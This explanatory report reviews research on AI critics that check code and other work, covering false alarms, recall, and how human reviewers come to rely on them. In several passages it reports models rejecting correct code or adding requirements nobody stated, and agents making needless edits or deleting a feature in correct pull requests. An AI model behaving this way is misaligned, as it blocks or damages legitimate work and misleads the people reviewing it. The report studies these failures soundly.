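Consider a critic that flags 80% of faulty items and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. The table shows what it would do with 1,000 items if a fifth of them were faulty, and if only a fiftieth were:

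| | 200 faulty items | 20 faulty items |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty items flagged | 160 | 16 |
| Sound items flagged | 80 | 98 |
| Share of flagged items that are faulty | 67% | 14% |
| Faulty items missed | 40 | 4 |

The critic is equally good in both cases, but the second has far more sound items, so false alarms there outnumber real catches by about six to one. With the time figures from the first worked example and one complaint per flagged item, the average complaint would save 65 minutes in the first case and lose 6 in the second. For 67% of its flags to be right again in the second case, the critic would have to wrongly flag only 0.8% of sound items instead of 10%.

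A critic can therefore become less useful as the author model improves, even if the critic stays the same. Tests can also overstate how often a critic's flags will be right in practice, because many use equal numbers of faulty and sound items. On such a test, this critic's flags would be right 89% of the time.

Current models have this problem too. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) tested 12 models on checking medical physics calculations, such as the settings for a dose of radiation. Half of the calculations contained a planted error. When the models saw only a colleague's final result, the five best raised false alarms on at most 4% of correct results, while the other seven did so on 11% to 85%. Nusrat estimated that if only 1% of calculations were wrong, at most 9% of the alarms from the seven weaker models would be real, compared with 20% to 100% for the five best. The figures for the best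 models are uncertain because each was tested on no more than 150 correct results, so a few more or fewer false alarms would change them a lot.

False alarms in this setting could introduce errors as well as waste time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 raised 16 of them, each with a "corrected" value that was wrong. Anyone who acted on one would have replaced a correct number with an incorrect one.

A critic's flags still carry information when only 14% of them are right, because a flagged item is seven times as likely to be faulty as an average one. Ignoring them can seem reasonable to a reviewer, since about six in seven are false alarms. But a reviewer who ignores them all loses the 16 real catches along with the 98 false alarms.

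*Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports that the software project curl permanently closed its bug bounty, which paid people for reporting security flaws, after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. Like a reviewer with a noisy critic, the maintainers had to search for real problems among many false reports, and they decided that the search was no longer worth the effort. The comparison is loose, because these reports came from strangers hoping for a reward and not from a company's own critic.

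### Settings for training a model and for helping a person

The best setting also depends on who or what receives the complaints. For automatic checks that help train a code-writing model, Trębacz and colleagues prioritise catching as many mistakes as possible, even if the checks are over-sensitive. For a reviewer that comments on people's pull requests, they accept missing somewhat more mistakes in return for fewer false alarms.

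The formula helps explain the difference. When a complaint only lowers a training score, nobody spends ten minutes checking it or loses patience. Training checks can also use extra information about the task, while a deployed reviewer often has to guess what the programmer intended. Many of its false alarms come from guessing wrong.

False alarms still do some harm in training, though, so an over-sensitive check is safest when its mistakes don't follow a pattern. Random false alarms mostly add noise, but if a check regularly flags the same kind of correct code, the author model will learn to avoid writing it. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model trained too hard against such a check could become overly cautious or write in a stilted way. McAleese and colleagues raise a related concern that critics that help human raters may remove some human biases but introduce consistent new ones.

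OpenAI lets teams adjust the deployed reviewer with written instructions. In its tests, the instructions ranged from requesting only the most critical and certain problems to requesting as many findings as possible. This makes sense because some missed flaws do much more harm than others. A team might want every suspected flaw reported in a payment system but almost no comments on a throwaway script.

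### The case against a quiet critic

The main objection to favouring precision is that a critic that complains less gives more clean reports on faulty work. In the earlier example of 1,000 items, 200 of them faulty, a stricter setting might reduce recall from 80% to 50% and the false alarm rate from 10% to 2%. The share of flagged items that are faulty would then rise from 67% to 86%, and the reviewer would have far fewer complaints to read. But the critic would miss 100 faulty items instead of 40, and the share of clean reports that are wrong would rise from about 5% to 11%. The formula doesn't fully capture this harm, because it treats an unreported flaw as though the critic had never run, when a clean report may lead the reviewer to look less carefully.

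A tool can also seem excellent to its users while missing most bugs, because they can't tell from its comments how many it missed. In the November study by Pereira and colleagues, 78% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist were useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known bugs. The researchers recommend testing a review tool on known defects before deploying it.

OpenAI argues that people stop using a noisy critic, so its higher recall is lost. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI write that "a system that is slow, noisy, or cumbersome will be bypassed". Others at the company could ignore the tool, so the team tried to make its comments trustworthy before increasing recall.

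This argument depends on how many flags people ignore. In the example above, the louder critic flags 160 faulty items and the quieter one flags 100. If reviewers read every flag from the quieter critic, the louder one is still better if they read more than five-eighths of its flags. Trębacz and colleagues don't report how reading habits changed between settings, so their argument is plausible but unproven. It is also weaker where an organisation can require people to answer every complaint, as it might in a security audit.

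### Model reviewers that reject correct code

Some models reject correct work even when nobody asks them for a long list of flaws. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models short Python functions, each in a correct and a buggy version, and asked whether each version met a written requirement. The models could not run the code.

On one set of 164 functions, GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct versions when it only had to answer yes or no. This rose to 59% when it also had to explain its answer, and to 73% when it had to explain any problem and fix it. The last prompt stopped it from accepting buggy code, but compared with the yes-or-no prompt, it accepted only four fewer buggy functions and rejected 77 more correct ones. This is worrying for critics, because they are meant to explain flaws and suggest fixes.

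The effect varied by model. Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected 34% of the correct functions, up from 26%. One open model rejected fewer of them when it had to explain its judgment, but more when it also had to suggest a fix.

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct code. Almost half claimed a general error in the logic, often without an example to show it. Another 14% added a requirement that nobody had stated, as CriticGPT did with the message that might not be a string. Most of the rest either claimed a mistake at a boundary, such as counting one item too many, or misread the requirement. Complaints about style or speed were rare, so telling a critic to skip nitpicks would not solve this problem.

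Those models are now old, and newer ones with better tools can do much better. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches (proposed fixes) for Django, a framework for building websites. The reviewers could run tests and were told to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a defect that mattered. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected just 2 of the 35 correct patches. However, it accepted 67% of the 55 wrong ones on its low effort setting and 45% on its high setting, which makes the model do more work.

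With this model and these instructions, missed flaws were a much bigger problem than false alarms. The true miss rate may be lower, because the original requests may not have required the behaviour that 32 of the wrong patches got wrong. Going from low to medium effort, Opus caught 11 more wrong patches and rejected no more correct ones, which is another example of extra work improving a critic without adding false alarms. The smallest model, Claude Haiku 5.5, caught 8 more wrong patches but also rejected 5 more correct ones.

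Over-correction can return when the instructions change. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), AI agents had to review and fix five pull requests that were already correct. Each model made 25 attempts. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made unnecessary edits every time. Claude Fable 5.1 did so 20 times and deleted the feature in the other five attempts. Yet in the study by Shen and colleagues, Sonnet 5.5 had rejected at most 3 of the 35 correct patches. The code was different, but the request probably matters too, since asking a model to fix something implies that it is broken. When the agents in *Fixed or Deleted?* also received a report from a separate checking tool that had found nothing to act on, they left the code alone in all 75 attempts.

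Running the code can also expose false complaints. Jin and Chen took each fix that a model proposed and ran it alongside the original code. They threw out the complaint if both versions passed the tests and behaved the same way. On the set of 164 functions, this reduced the average share of correct code rejected from 55% to 16%, though slightly more buggy code got through for most models. The method relied partly on tests that came with the functions, and new code often has no such tests.

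In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave models different kinds of evidence about 122 patches. With an organised but unchecked summary of possible omissions, GPT-4.1 rejected 69% of the defective patches and 62% of the acceptable ones, only slightly better than guessing. With the results of the official tests, it judged all 122 correctly. But when the researchers replaced those tests with automatic checks and generated tests, and left the unresolved cases to a small model, the system caught 76% of the defects and still rejected 66% of the acceptable patches.

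The generated tests were much better evidence for a complaint than for a clean report. Of the patches that failed one, 82% were defective, but only 30% of those that passed were correct.

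## Testing whether a critic helps people find errors

A critic can have good recall and precision without helping reviewers find errors. Reviewers might dismiss its correct complaints, accept its false ones, or search less carefully because the critic has already checked the work. Testing whether a critic helps therefore requires experiments with human reviewers.

### What a fair test compares

A fair test compares a reviewer alone, a critic alone, and the two together on the same work. Reviewers should be assigned to that work at random.

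Leaving out a condition can change the conclusion. In the earlier example of work with ten flaws, the reviewer alone found five, the critic alone found six, and the team found six. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) call it human augmentation when a team does better than the person alone, and human-AI synergy when it does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. The team in the example shows augmentation but not synergy, because it found more flaws than the reviewer but no more than the critic. Augmentation may still be enough if the law or ordinary caution requires a person to make the decision.

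Researchers also have to choose what to score. They can count the flaws a reviewer finds, which works best with seeded errors. They can ask other people to rate the written review, which works for almost any task but may reward style. They can also check whether the reviewer's final verdict was correct, but only if they already know the right answer. A reviewer can score well on one measure and badly on another. For example, someone who lists six minor flaws in the "/safedir" function and then wrongly approves it would score well on flaws found but badly on the verdict.

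### Finding more flaws in summaries

Saunders and colleagues tested their critic by asking people to write as many different critiques of a summary as they could. For each question, three people worked alone and three saw up to eight critiques from the model, sorted by the model's estimate of how helpful they were. The three who saw critiques could accept one with a single click and edit it. In each group of three, one person reviewed a summary written by the model, another an honest summary written by a person, and the third a summary that a person had made deliberately misleading.

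People with the critic found about 50% more flaws. On the model's summaries, people working alone found something to criticise 54% of the time and gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. With the critic, they found something 78% of the time and the average rating fell to 4.9. The critic didn't save time or add much. In an earlier version of the experiment, people spent about 6.3 minutes per summary whether or not they saw eight critiques, but they reported an average of 1.31 flaws with the critiques and 0.74 without them.

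Some of these extra flaws could have been spurious, so the researchers asked the people who had written the misleading summaries to check the critiques. They judged 71% of the assisted critiques valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones, so the extra critiques were about as accurate as the rest. Reviewers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the critic and 27% of the time without it, each with a margin of error of about five percentage points. Saunders and colleagues describe this as 50% more often, but 45% is about two-thirds more than 27%.

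This is good evidence that a critic can help people notice flaws they would have missed. The largest increase was in the number of minor flaws people found, especially missing information, but they also found more major and critical ones. Even with the critic, they missed the planted flaw more than half the time.

It's less clear whether people kept looking for flaws that the critic had missed. The experiment had no critic-only condition. The assisted group accepted about as many of the model's critiques as the unassisted group found in total. If the assisted group reported 50% more flaws overall, they must have written only about half as many critiques of their own as the unassisted group did. Some of that drop is harmless, since people didn't need to write out flaws already on the list. But they were also instructed to read only as much of the passage as they needed, and having the list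 may have led some of them to stop early.

### CriticGPT and the 60% figure

McAleese and colleagues compared all three conditions on code. Their contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each review and could run the code and consult manuals. In the assisted condition, the review form already contained CriticGPT's comments. Contractors often kept these comments unchanged and often deleted them, but they were less likely to reword them or add their own.

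Other contractors from the same pool then rated the reviews without knowing who or what had written them. These are the results for code with natural bugs that an earlier contractor had caught:

| | Reviewer alone | CriticGPT alone | Reviewer with CriticGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Lowest | Higher | No higher than CriticGPT alone |
| Nitpicks and spurious complaints | Fewest | Most | In between |
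| How often raters preferred it to an unassisted person's review | – | 62.8% | 60.4% |

The 60.4% figure became the study's best-known result. OpenAI's announcement says that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time". The figure is a preference rate, so it measures how often raters preferred the assisted review, not how much better that review was. If the critic made no difference, the rate would be 50%. Press reports that people perform 60% better with CriticGPT misread the figure. For example, if the assisted review reported one more real bug in 60 out of 100 comparisons and one fewer in the other 40, and raters always preferred the review that reported more, the preference rate would be 60%. Yet assisted reviewers would find an average of only 0.2 more bugs per review.

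The preference is unlikely to be due to chance. McAleese and colleagues report a 69% confidence interval of 58.0% to 62.8%; the more usual 95% interval would be about 56% to 65%. The difference between the team's 60.4% and CriticGPT's 62.8% is too small to mean much.

The reviewers helped most clearly by removing bad complaints. Lowering CriticGPT's length bonus could also reduce these complaints, but its critiques would then be less comprehensive than the team's. CriticGPT alone did not match the team on both measures at any setting tested.

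But the team's reviews were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's, so there is little sign that the reviewers found many more serious problems. They may have pointed out some real problems that CriticGPT missed and deleted about as many of its correct complaints, but a rating of the whole review can't show this. The comprehensiveness ratings are also fairly weak evidence. Raters had to say whether a review missed any clear and severe problem, and they wouldn't mark it down for missing a problem they hadn't noticed themselves.

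CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more seeded bugs than unassisted contractors did. McAleese and colleagues think this is mainly because contractors wrote fewer comments when they worked alone, and that gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs mattered less. If that's right, some of the critic's benefit may come from getting people to write longer reviews. A study could test this by giving the unassisted group a checklist.

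### A second look at "flawless" answers

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these answers were not about code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the person said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time.

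The 24% comes only from answers that CriticGPT had flagged. If the critic is any good, these answers are worse on average than the rest, and an unassisted reviewer would probably have marked down more than 6% of them. The difference between 6% and 24% therefore doesn't mean that CriticGPT makes people four times as good at finding errors.

The total number of errors found also depends on how many answers the critic flags. Unassisted reviewers who rechecked 1,000 "flawless" answers would mark down 60. If the critic flagged 200 of those answers, assisted reviewers would check only the 200 and mark down 48. They would find fewer bad answers, but with only a fifth as many reviews.

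The reviewers had also read the complaint before they gave their rating. Some may have accepted a false complaint, which OpenAI acknowledges sometimes happens. The 24% therefore reflects which answers the critic chose, the real problems it pointed out, and how persuasive it was. To separate these effects, researchers could give the same flagged answers to two groups, show the critiques to only one, and have experts decide which answers were bad.

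The result is better evidence that a critic can identify answers worth rechecking. McAleese and colleagues found that reviewers were more likely to catch a problem, and saw fewer hallucinated problems, when they started with the answers whose critiques had the highest reward model scores. Even so, about three-quarters of the flagged answers did not receive a substantially lower rating.

### Choosing the correct program

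In one experiment, McAleese and colleagues knew which programs were correct, and the critic did not significantly help people identify them. They used hard programming competition problems, which come with tests that show whether a program is correct. For each problem they collected one program that passed and one that failed. Contractors saw both programs, with a critique of each, and had 20 minutes to choose the correct one without running any code.

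McAleese and colleagues call the results "broadly negative". Contractors with critiques did slightly better, but the difference could have been due to chance. There was plenty of room for improvement, because people's accuracy fell sharply as the problems got harder.

The researchers suspect that the critic was at a disadvantage because it used less computing power than they spent producing the programs. ChatGPT could rarely solve these problems, so they had to sample a large number of programs to find pairs that people struggled to tell apart. The critic got only one attempt at each program and couldn't spot the bugs. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it by giving the critic much more computing power. They also used an early critic without the search procedure, so the result is weaker evidence about the final version of CriticGPT.

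The format may have added to the difficulty. When a critic finds fault with both programs, it helps the reader choose between them only if the reader can tell which complaints are real. The contractors had less than half the time that reviewers typically took in the main experiment, and they couldn't check a complaint by running the code.

Saunders and colleagues had a similar experience two years earlier. Before asking people to list flaws, they asked them to choose the better of two summaries, and treated the combined judgement of five people as the right answer. Critiques written by people made a single reviewer significantly more accurate, but the improvement from model-written critiques was not statistically significant. The researchers dropped this design because it needed too much labelling to detect an effect.

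In both studies, the positive results came from counting flaws or rating reviews, while the tests of whether people made the right choice were inconclusive or negative. The tests of choice were smaller parts of each project and used weaker critics than those available now, but they are closest to what a reviewer does when deciding whether to approve work. A longer list of flaws doesn't necessarily lead to a better decision, especially if most of the extra flaws are minor.

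Current models would do far better on these competition problems, and a repeat of the experiment might well find a benefit. But the models that write the programs have also improved, so the failing programs would be harder to catch.

### Results from other human-AI teams

Research on other kinds of AI assistance suggests that this pattern is common. Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations.

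Compared with people alone, the teams did better, with a g of 0.64. Compared with whichever was better out of the person and the AI, they did worse, with a g of −0.23. On average, then, there was augmentation but no synergy. Results varied a lot between experiments, and much of the variation depended on who was better at the task to begin with:

| Experiments included | Team compared with the better of the two (Hedges' g) |
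|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| People better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 (could be due to chance) |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. They describe a set of experiments that used the same interface and an AI with 73% accuracy for three tasks, including classifying pictures of birds and detecting fake hotel reviews. On the birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. On the hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to follow the AI every time.

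This matters for critics because developers most want help where reviewers are weak. If a critic is better than the reviewer at finding bugs, as CriticGPT was on seeded bugs, then going by these results, the reviewer will improve but may also reject some of the critic's correct findings. However, the averages are a rough guide at best. Most of the AI systems in the meta-analysis suggested a complete decision, such as "fake" or "genuine", whereas a critic gives the reviewer reasons to weigh. Writing a review is also partly a creative task, and most of the experiments predate modern language models.

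Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations from the AI made no significant difference to the teams' results. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reexamined the same 74 papers and proposed that explanations had not helped because most participants had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. Only 10 of the papers included conditions where people found out whether each answer had been right. When people had both explanations and this kind of feedback, the average g was 0.30, although the range of plausible values included zero. With explanations but no feedback, it was clearly negative, at −0.31.

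No study in the collection randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so something else about the studies with feedback may explain their better results. Still, many code reviewers are in the less promising situation, where the critic explains its complaints but the reviewer may not learn for months, if ever, that they approved a bug.

### Recent experiments with known answers

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested 192 people on questions they had little chance of answering from their own knowledge, about medicine, two areas of law, and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each participant answered four two-choice questions, then discussed them with a language model and could change their answers. Participants knew that the model was right most of the time but not always.

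Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model alone was right 75% of the time, a statistically significant difference. Participants would have done better to accept all of the model's answers. Half of them also read the model's arguments for both possible answers before the discussion. This didn't significantly improve their accuracy overall, but they did better than the other half on questions the model got wrong.

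Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people chatting with a model had done better than either the model or people alone. On factual questions, people who had longer conversations were less likely to get the right answer. The reanalysis suggests that part of the benefit came from people answering the questions they already knew and copying the model on the rest. That strategy stops helping once the model can correctly answer every question the person can. This is a good reason for researchers to check whether assisted reviewers can catch errors outside their own expertise.

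*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from a courthouse experiment with an assistant that checks debt collection cases. A default judgment lets the company collecting a debt win because the person it sued hasn't responded, so court staff have to check the paperwork themselves. The assistant marks whether each legal requirement is met and quotes the passages that support its answer. Unlike a pure critic, it also covers requirements where it finds nothing wrong.

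The researchers gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and then 12 cases each, with a limit of 10 minutes per case. They randomly assigned the students to work with or without the assistant and also scored the assistant alone, so the study had all three conditions of a fair test. They took the right answers from the majority view of three trained annotators. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on average and spent about 26% less time on each requirement. These are the accuracy figures:

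| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and whether the claim is in time | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Amount of the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Record of who has owned the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
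| Request matches the original complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

The teams did at least slightly better than the assistant on six of the seven requirements, but the differences were small and not statistically significant. The study is therefore much stronger evidence of augmentation than of synergy. Students using the assistant corrected most of its mistakes, but they also accepted some that students working alone did not make.

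Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. The precision and recall that Worledge and colleagues report imply that students alone caught about 67 of the 89 defects they came across, and students with the assistant caught about 75. Over the same five requirements, wrong rejections of sound paperwork fell from about 128 to about 70. Students working alone rejected too much, and the quoted evidence helped them see when a requirement had been met. The earlier experiments might lead one to expect more false alarms, since a critic usually adds complaints.

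The students' defect counts are small, and real court staff have more experience and less time. The website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied at the time limit, which could have hurt the slower, unassisted group. But the result shows that an assistant can improve people's final decisions as well as increase the number of flaws they list.

The tasks differ most in how easily people could check what the AI told them. A law student can confirm a payment date in seconds from the highlighted line, but might need several minutes to find it in the file, since files average 55 pages. The three requirements with the largest gains in accuracy all required this kind of search. In the competition experiment, a contractor who couldn't run the code had to work through a difficult program to confirm a complaint, which may have been almost as hard as finding the bug. Participants in the study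 by Recchia and colleagues had no independent source during the discussion, so they mostly had to judge the model by its own answers.

Claims about code can be harder to check than they look. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), 86 Python programmers judged assertions, which are statements of what should be true when a program runs. They correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, with about equal confidence in both cases. Poor explanations made them less accurate and more confident. A critic can avoid much of this difficulty by backing its complaint with a failing test or an input the reviewer can try.

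Critics may also help people more with minor flaws, because these are easier to check. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers with AI-written reviews found more low-severity issues but no more high-severity ones. A developer can often see a typo or a missing check on the line that the critic quotes, while a serious bug may depend on several parts of a program.

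## How reviewers come to rely on the critic

In an experiment described in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) found that AI-written reviews help people find more of the minor issues but no more of the serious ones. They had seeded issues in the code, so they knew which ones the AI had missed, and reviewers found very few of those.

### Starting from an AI's comments

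Tufano and colleagues recruited 29 developers with a median of ten years' programming experience. They reviewed short programs of 75 to 528 lines, such as a maze generator and a to-do list. The researchers had seeded 48 issues across six programs, each with a Java and a Python version. About three in ten were bugs. The rest, such as duplicated code or a comment that didn't match what the function did, made the code harder to maintain.

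The researchers asked each developer to review three programs under three different conditions. For one program, the developer had no help. For another, the developer started from a review by GPT-4, which the researchers had simply asked for a detailed code review. For the third, the developer started from a "perfect" review that covered every seeded issue. The researchers had written this one themselves and had ChatGPT rephrase it, but they told the developers that it was automatic. In both assisted conditions, developers could delete or edit the comments and add their own. The analysis covers 24 reviews in each condition:

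| | No critic | GPT-4 review | "Perfect" review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded issues in the review they started from | – | 42% (mean) | 100% |
| Seeded issues in their final review (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| All issues in their final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Issues kept from the review they started from (mean) | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues they added themselves | 7.7 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Distinct lines commented on, all reviewers together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
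| Median time | 37 minutes | 42 minutes | 50 minutes |

GPT-4's comments made the final reviews much longer, but the reviews didn't catch a larger share of the seeded issues. On average, developers kept 89% of the issues that GPT-4 reported. Many of these were minor. Two outside developers rated the issues from 1 (not necessary to fix) to 3 (serious enough to block approval), and the seeded issues averaged 2.2, compared with 1.6 for the other issues GPT-4 raised. In one comment, GPT-4 praised a method's logic and suggested adding comments to explain its conditions. It missed a bug in a number converter that used base 8 for hexadecimal, which is base 16.

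Tufano and colleagues also found that assisted reviewers concentrated on the lines GPT-4 had commented on. An assisted review covered about as many lines as an unassisted one, but assisted reviewers of the same program tended to cover the same lines. In one of the Java programs, three unassisted reviewers raised eight issues on lines that only one of them mentioned, while three assisted reviewers raised only three such issues. A second reviewer may therefore add less when both start from the same critique.

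Some of this overlap is unavoidable, since reviewers who keep the same comments will cover the same lines. The number of issues people added themselves is better evidence of how much they searched, and it fell from 7.7 to 4.7. That drop overstates how much less they searched, because reviewers had no reason to write up an issue already on the list. They hadn't stopped searching altogether, since reviewers with the perfect list still added an average of 5.6 issues, although none of the seeded ones were left to find.

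The critic didn't save time either. Reviews took somewhat longer with either kind of help, though the differences could be due to chance. Even when all the comments were correct, developers had to read each one, find the code it referred to and check it. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* cites a separate industrial study of 4,335 pull requests in which automated comments were associated with longer average closing times.

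### Estimating what reviewers stop finding

A simple model shows how little the assisted reviewers seem to have added. Let *r* be the critic's recall, *a* the share of its correct complaints that the reviewer accepts, and *s* the share of the flaws it missed that the reviewer finds. Then:

team detection = r × a + (1 − r) × s

In the experiment, r was 0.42 and team detection was 0.50. Reviewers kept nearly everything in the perfect review, so a was probably close to 1 for the seeded issues. With a = 1, s is (0.50 − 0.42) / 0.58, or about 0.14, which means assisted reviewers found only about one in seven of the seeded issues that GPT-4 missed. Unassisted reviewers found half of all seeded issues. If assisted reviewers had also found half of the issues GPT-4 missed, team detection would have been 0.42 + 0.58 × 0.50 = 0.71.

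These numbers are rough. If a is instead the share of all GPT-4's issues that reviewers kept, 0.89, then s rises to 0.22. The calculation also combines a mean (42%) with medians (50%), and the two can differ a lot here because each program had only one to seven seeded issues. On a program with one issue, a reviewer scores either 0% or 100%. The study was also small. The estimated effect of GPT-4's review on the odds of finding a seeded issue was almost zero, but the margin of error runs from about half the odds to about double.

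A more serious problem is that flaws a critic misses may also be harder for people. If so, unassisted reviewers would have found fewer than half of the issues GPT-4 missed, and comparing 14% with 50% exaggerates the effect of reliance. The table shows how much this could matter. In every row, unassisted reviewers find 50% of the seeded issues overall and assisted reviewers find 14% of those GPT-4 missed:

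| Unassisted detection of issues GPT-4 reported | Unassisted detection of issues GPT-4 missed | Drop due to reliance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 36 points |
| 70% | 36% | 22 points |
| 90% | 21% | 7 points |
| 100% | 14% | None |

The last row is an extreme case in which people could already find everything GPT-4 reported, so its review added nothing and did no harm. The unassisted reviewers are unlikely to have been that good at finding those issues, but the same overall results are compatible with either a lot of over-reliance or very little. To tell which, researchers have to measure how often people working without the critic find the flaws it misses.

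### Cancers that the software failed to mark

Researchers in breast cancer screening have made this comparison. Specialists called readers examine X-rays of the breast (mammograms) and decide whether to recall the patient for more tests. Long before language models existed, some readers began using software that marks suspicious areas. Like a critic, the software points to possible problems and leaves the decision to a person.

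Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, gave 20 readers a set of 60 cases with the software's marks. The set contained 30 cancers, and the researchers had deliberately chosen many that the software got wrong. It had marked 10 cancers correctly and put marks only in the wrong place on 11. The other 9 had no marks at all, which is the equivalent of a clean report. Nineteen other readers saw the same cases without the software. The table shows how often each group correctly recalled the patient:

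| What the software did | Readers without the software | Readers with the software |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 90% | 81% |
| Marked only the wrong place | 66% | 53% |
| Marked nothing | 46% | 21% |

The unmarked cancers were harder to detect. Without software, readers recalled 46% of them, compared with 90% of the cancers that the software could mark correctly. But readers who had the software recalled only 21% of the unmarked cancers, so difficulty explains only part of their poor performance on them.

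The researchers didn't assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. The group with the software also detected fewer of the correctly marked cancers, by 9 percentage points, although this could be due to chance. If those readers were weaker or more cautious, that would account for 9 of the 25 points lost on unmarked cancers, leaving 16. Six of the cancers may also have been impossible to see on the X-rays. With those removed, the gap for unmarked cancers was still 21 points (54% detected without the software and 33% with it).

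Alberdi and colleagues suggest two explanations. Readers may have searched less carefully when they saw no marks. They may also have noticed something suspicious and then decided it was harmless because the software hadn't marked it. The second explanation matters for code review because it can happen even when someone reads carefully, so requiring reviewers to read every line would not prevent it. For example, a reviewer could notice that the "/safedir" function compares characters, wonder whether that is safe, and let it pass because the critic didn't object.

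The researchers had told readers to examine the X-rays as usual before looking at the software's output. They don't know how strictly readers followed this instruction, but it evidently didn't prevent the effect.

A recent experiment with newer AI found a similar drop. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten experienced readers from the UK's National Health Service judged 60 cases without help, then judged them again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. For the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. The same people judged the same cases both times, so differences in case difficulty or reader skill can't explain the drop. However, the unaided reading always came first, so the order may have had some effect.

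Taib and colleagues also tracked the readers' eyes. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers fixed their gaze on 0.44 points per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. The lower rate is consistent with a less thorough search, but a 6% decrease seems too small to explain the loss of nearly half of the detections. It's plausible that readers looked at some of these cancers and dismissed them, as Alberdi and colleagues suggested, but the fixation rate alone can't confirm this.

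Both experiments used far more machine errors than readers would meet in practice. The software was wrong about two-thirds of the cancers in the first, and the AI was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases in the second. This lets researchers measure what happens when the machine fails, but it is weak evidence of how often patients are harmed. In the larger clinical trial that preceded the study by Alberdi and colleagues, the software missed a smaller share of cancers and had no significant effect on readers' average performance. Such an average can hide harm on the cases the software misses if gains on the others offset it.

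### Accepting complaints that are wrong

Reviewers can also make commission errors by accepting false complaints. Developers kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 raised, but this figure doesn't show how many were false, because Tufano and colleagues treated an issue as valid if the reviewer kept it. Many were probably true but minor.

Keeping a comment in an experiment also takes very little effort. In real projects, someone has to change the code, and people are much choosier. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions made by AI agents, compared with 56.5% of those made by human reviewers. The lower rate for AI suggestions could reflect sensible filtering, or under-reliance if some of the rejected suggestions were correct.

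In the CriticGPT study by McAleese and colleagues, contractors often deleted the critic's comments, and did so more often than they added their own, so they spent more of their effort judging its comments than adding to them. The experiment with GPT-4's reviews had a similar result. But the CriticGPT contractors also wrote fairly few comments when they worked alone, so the small number of additions doesn't prove that they searched less when they had the critic.

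Contractors deleted only some of the critic's bad complaints. Assisted reviews still contained more nitpicks and spurious complaints than reviews by contractors working alone, and at least some of the difference must come from bad complaints that contractors saw and left in.

Breast screening gives a more detailed count. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, had four radiologists review mammograms that already carried a first reader's annotations. The first reader was an AI system in about half of the cases and another radiologist in the rest. These are the combined results, counted by breast:

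| What the first reader did | Number of readings | What the second reader did |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged a cancer | 316 | Kept 303 flags and dismissed 13 |
| Missed a cancer | 52 | Found 20 and missed 32 |
| Flagged a healthy breast | 394 | Kept 201 flags and dismissed 193 |
| Passed a healthy breast | 998 | Agreed on 943 and flagged 55 |

Second readers kept 51% of the first reader's false flags when they checked them, but raised a false alarm on only 5.5% of the healthy breasts that the first reader had passed. The first reader's influence doesn't account for all of that difference, because a breast that looks suspicious to one person will often look suspicious to another.

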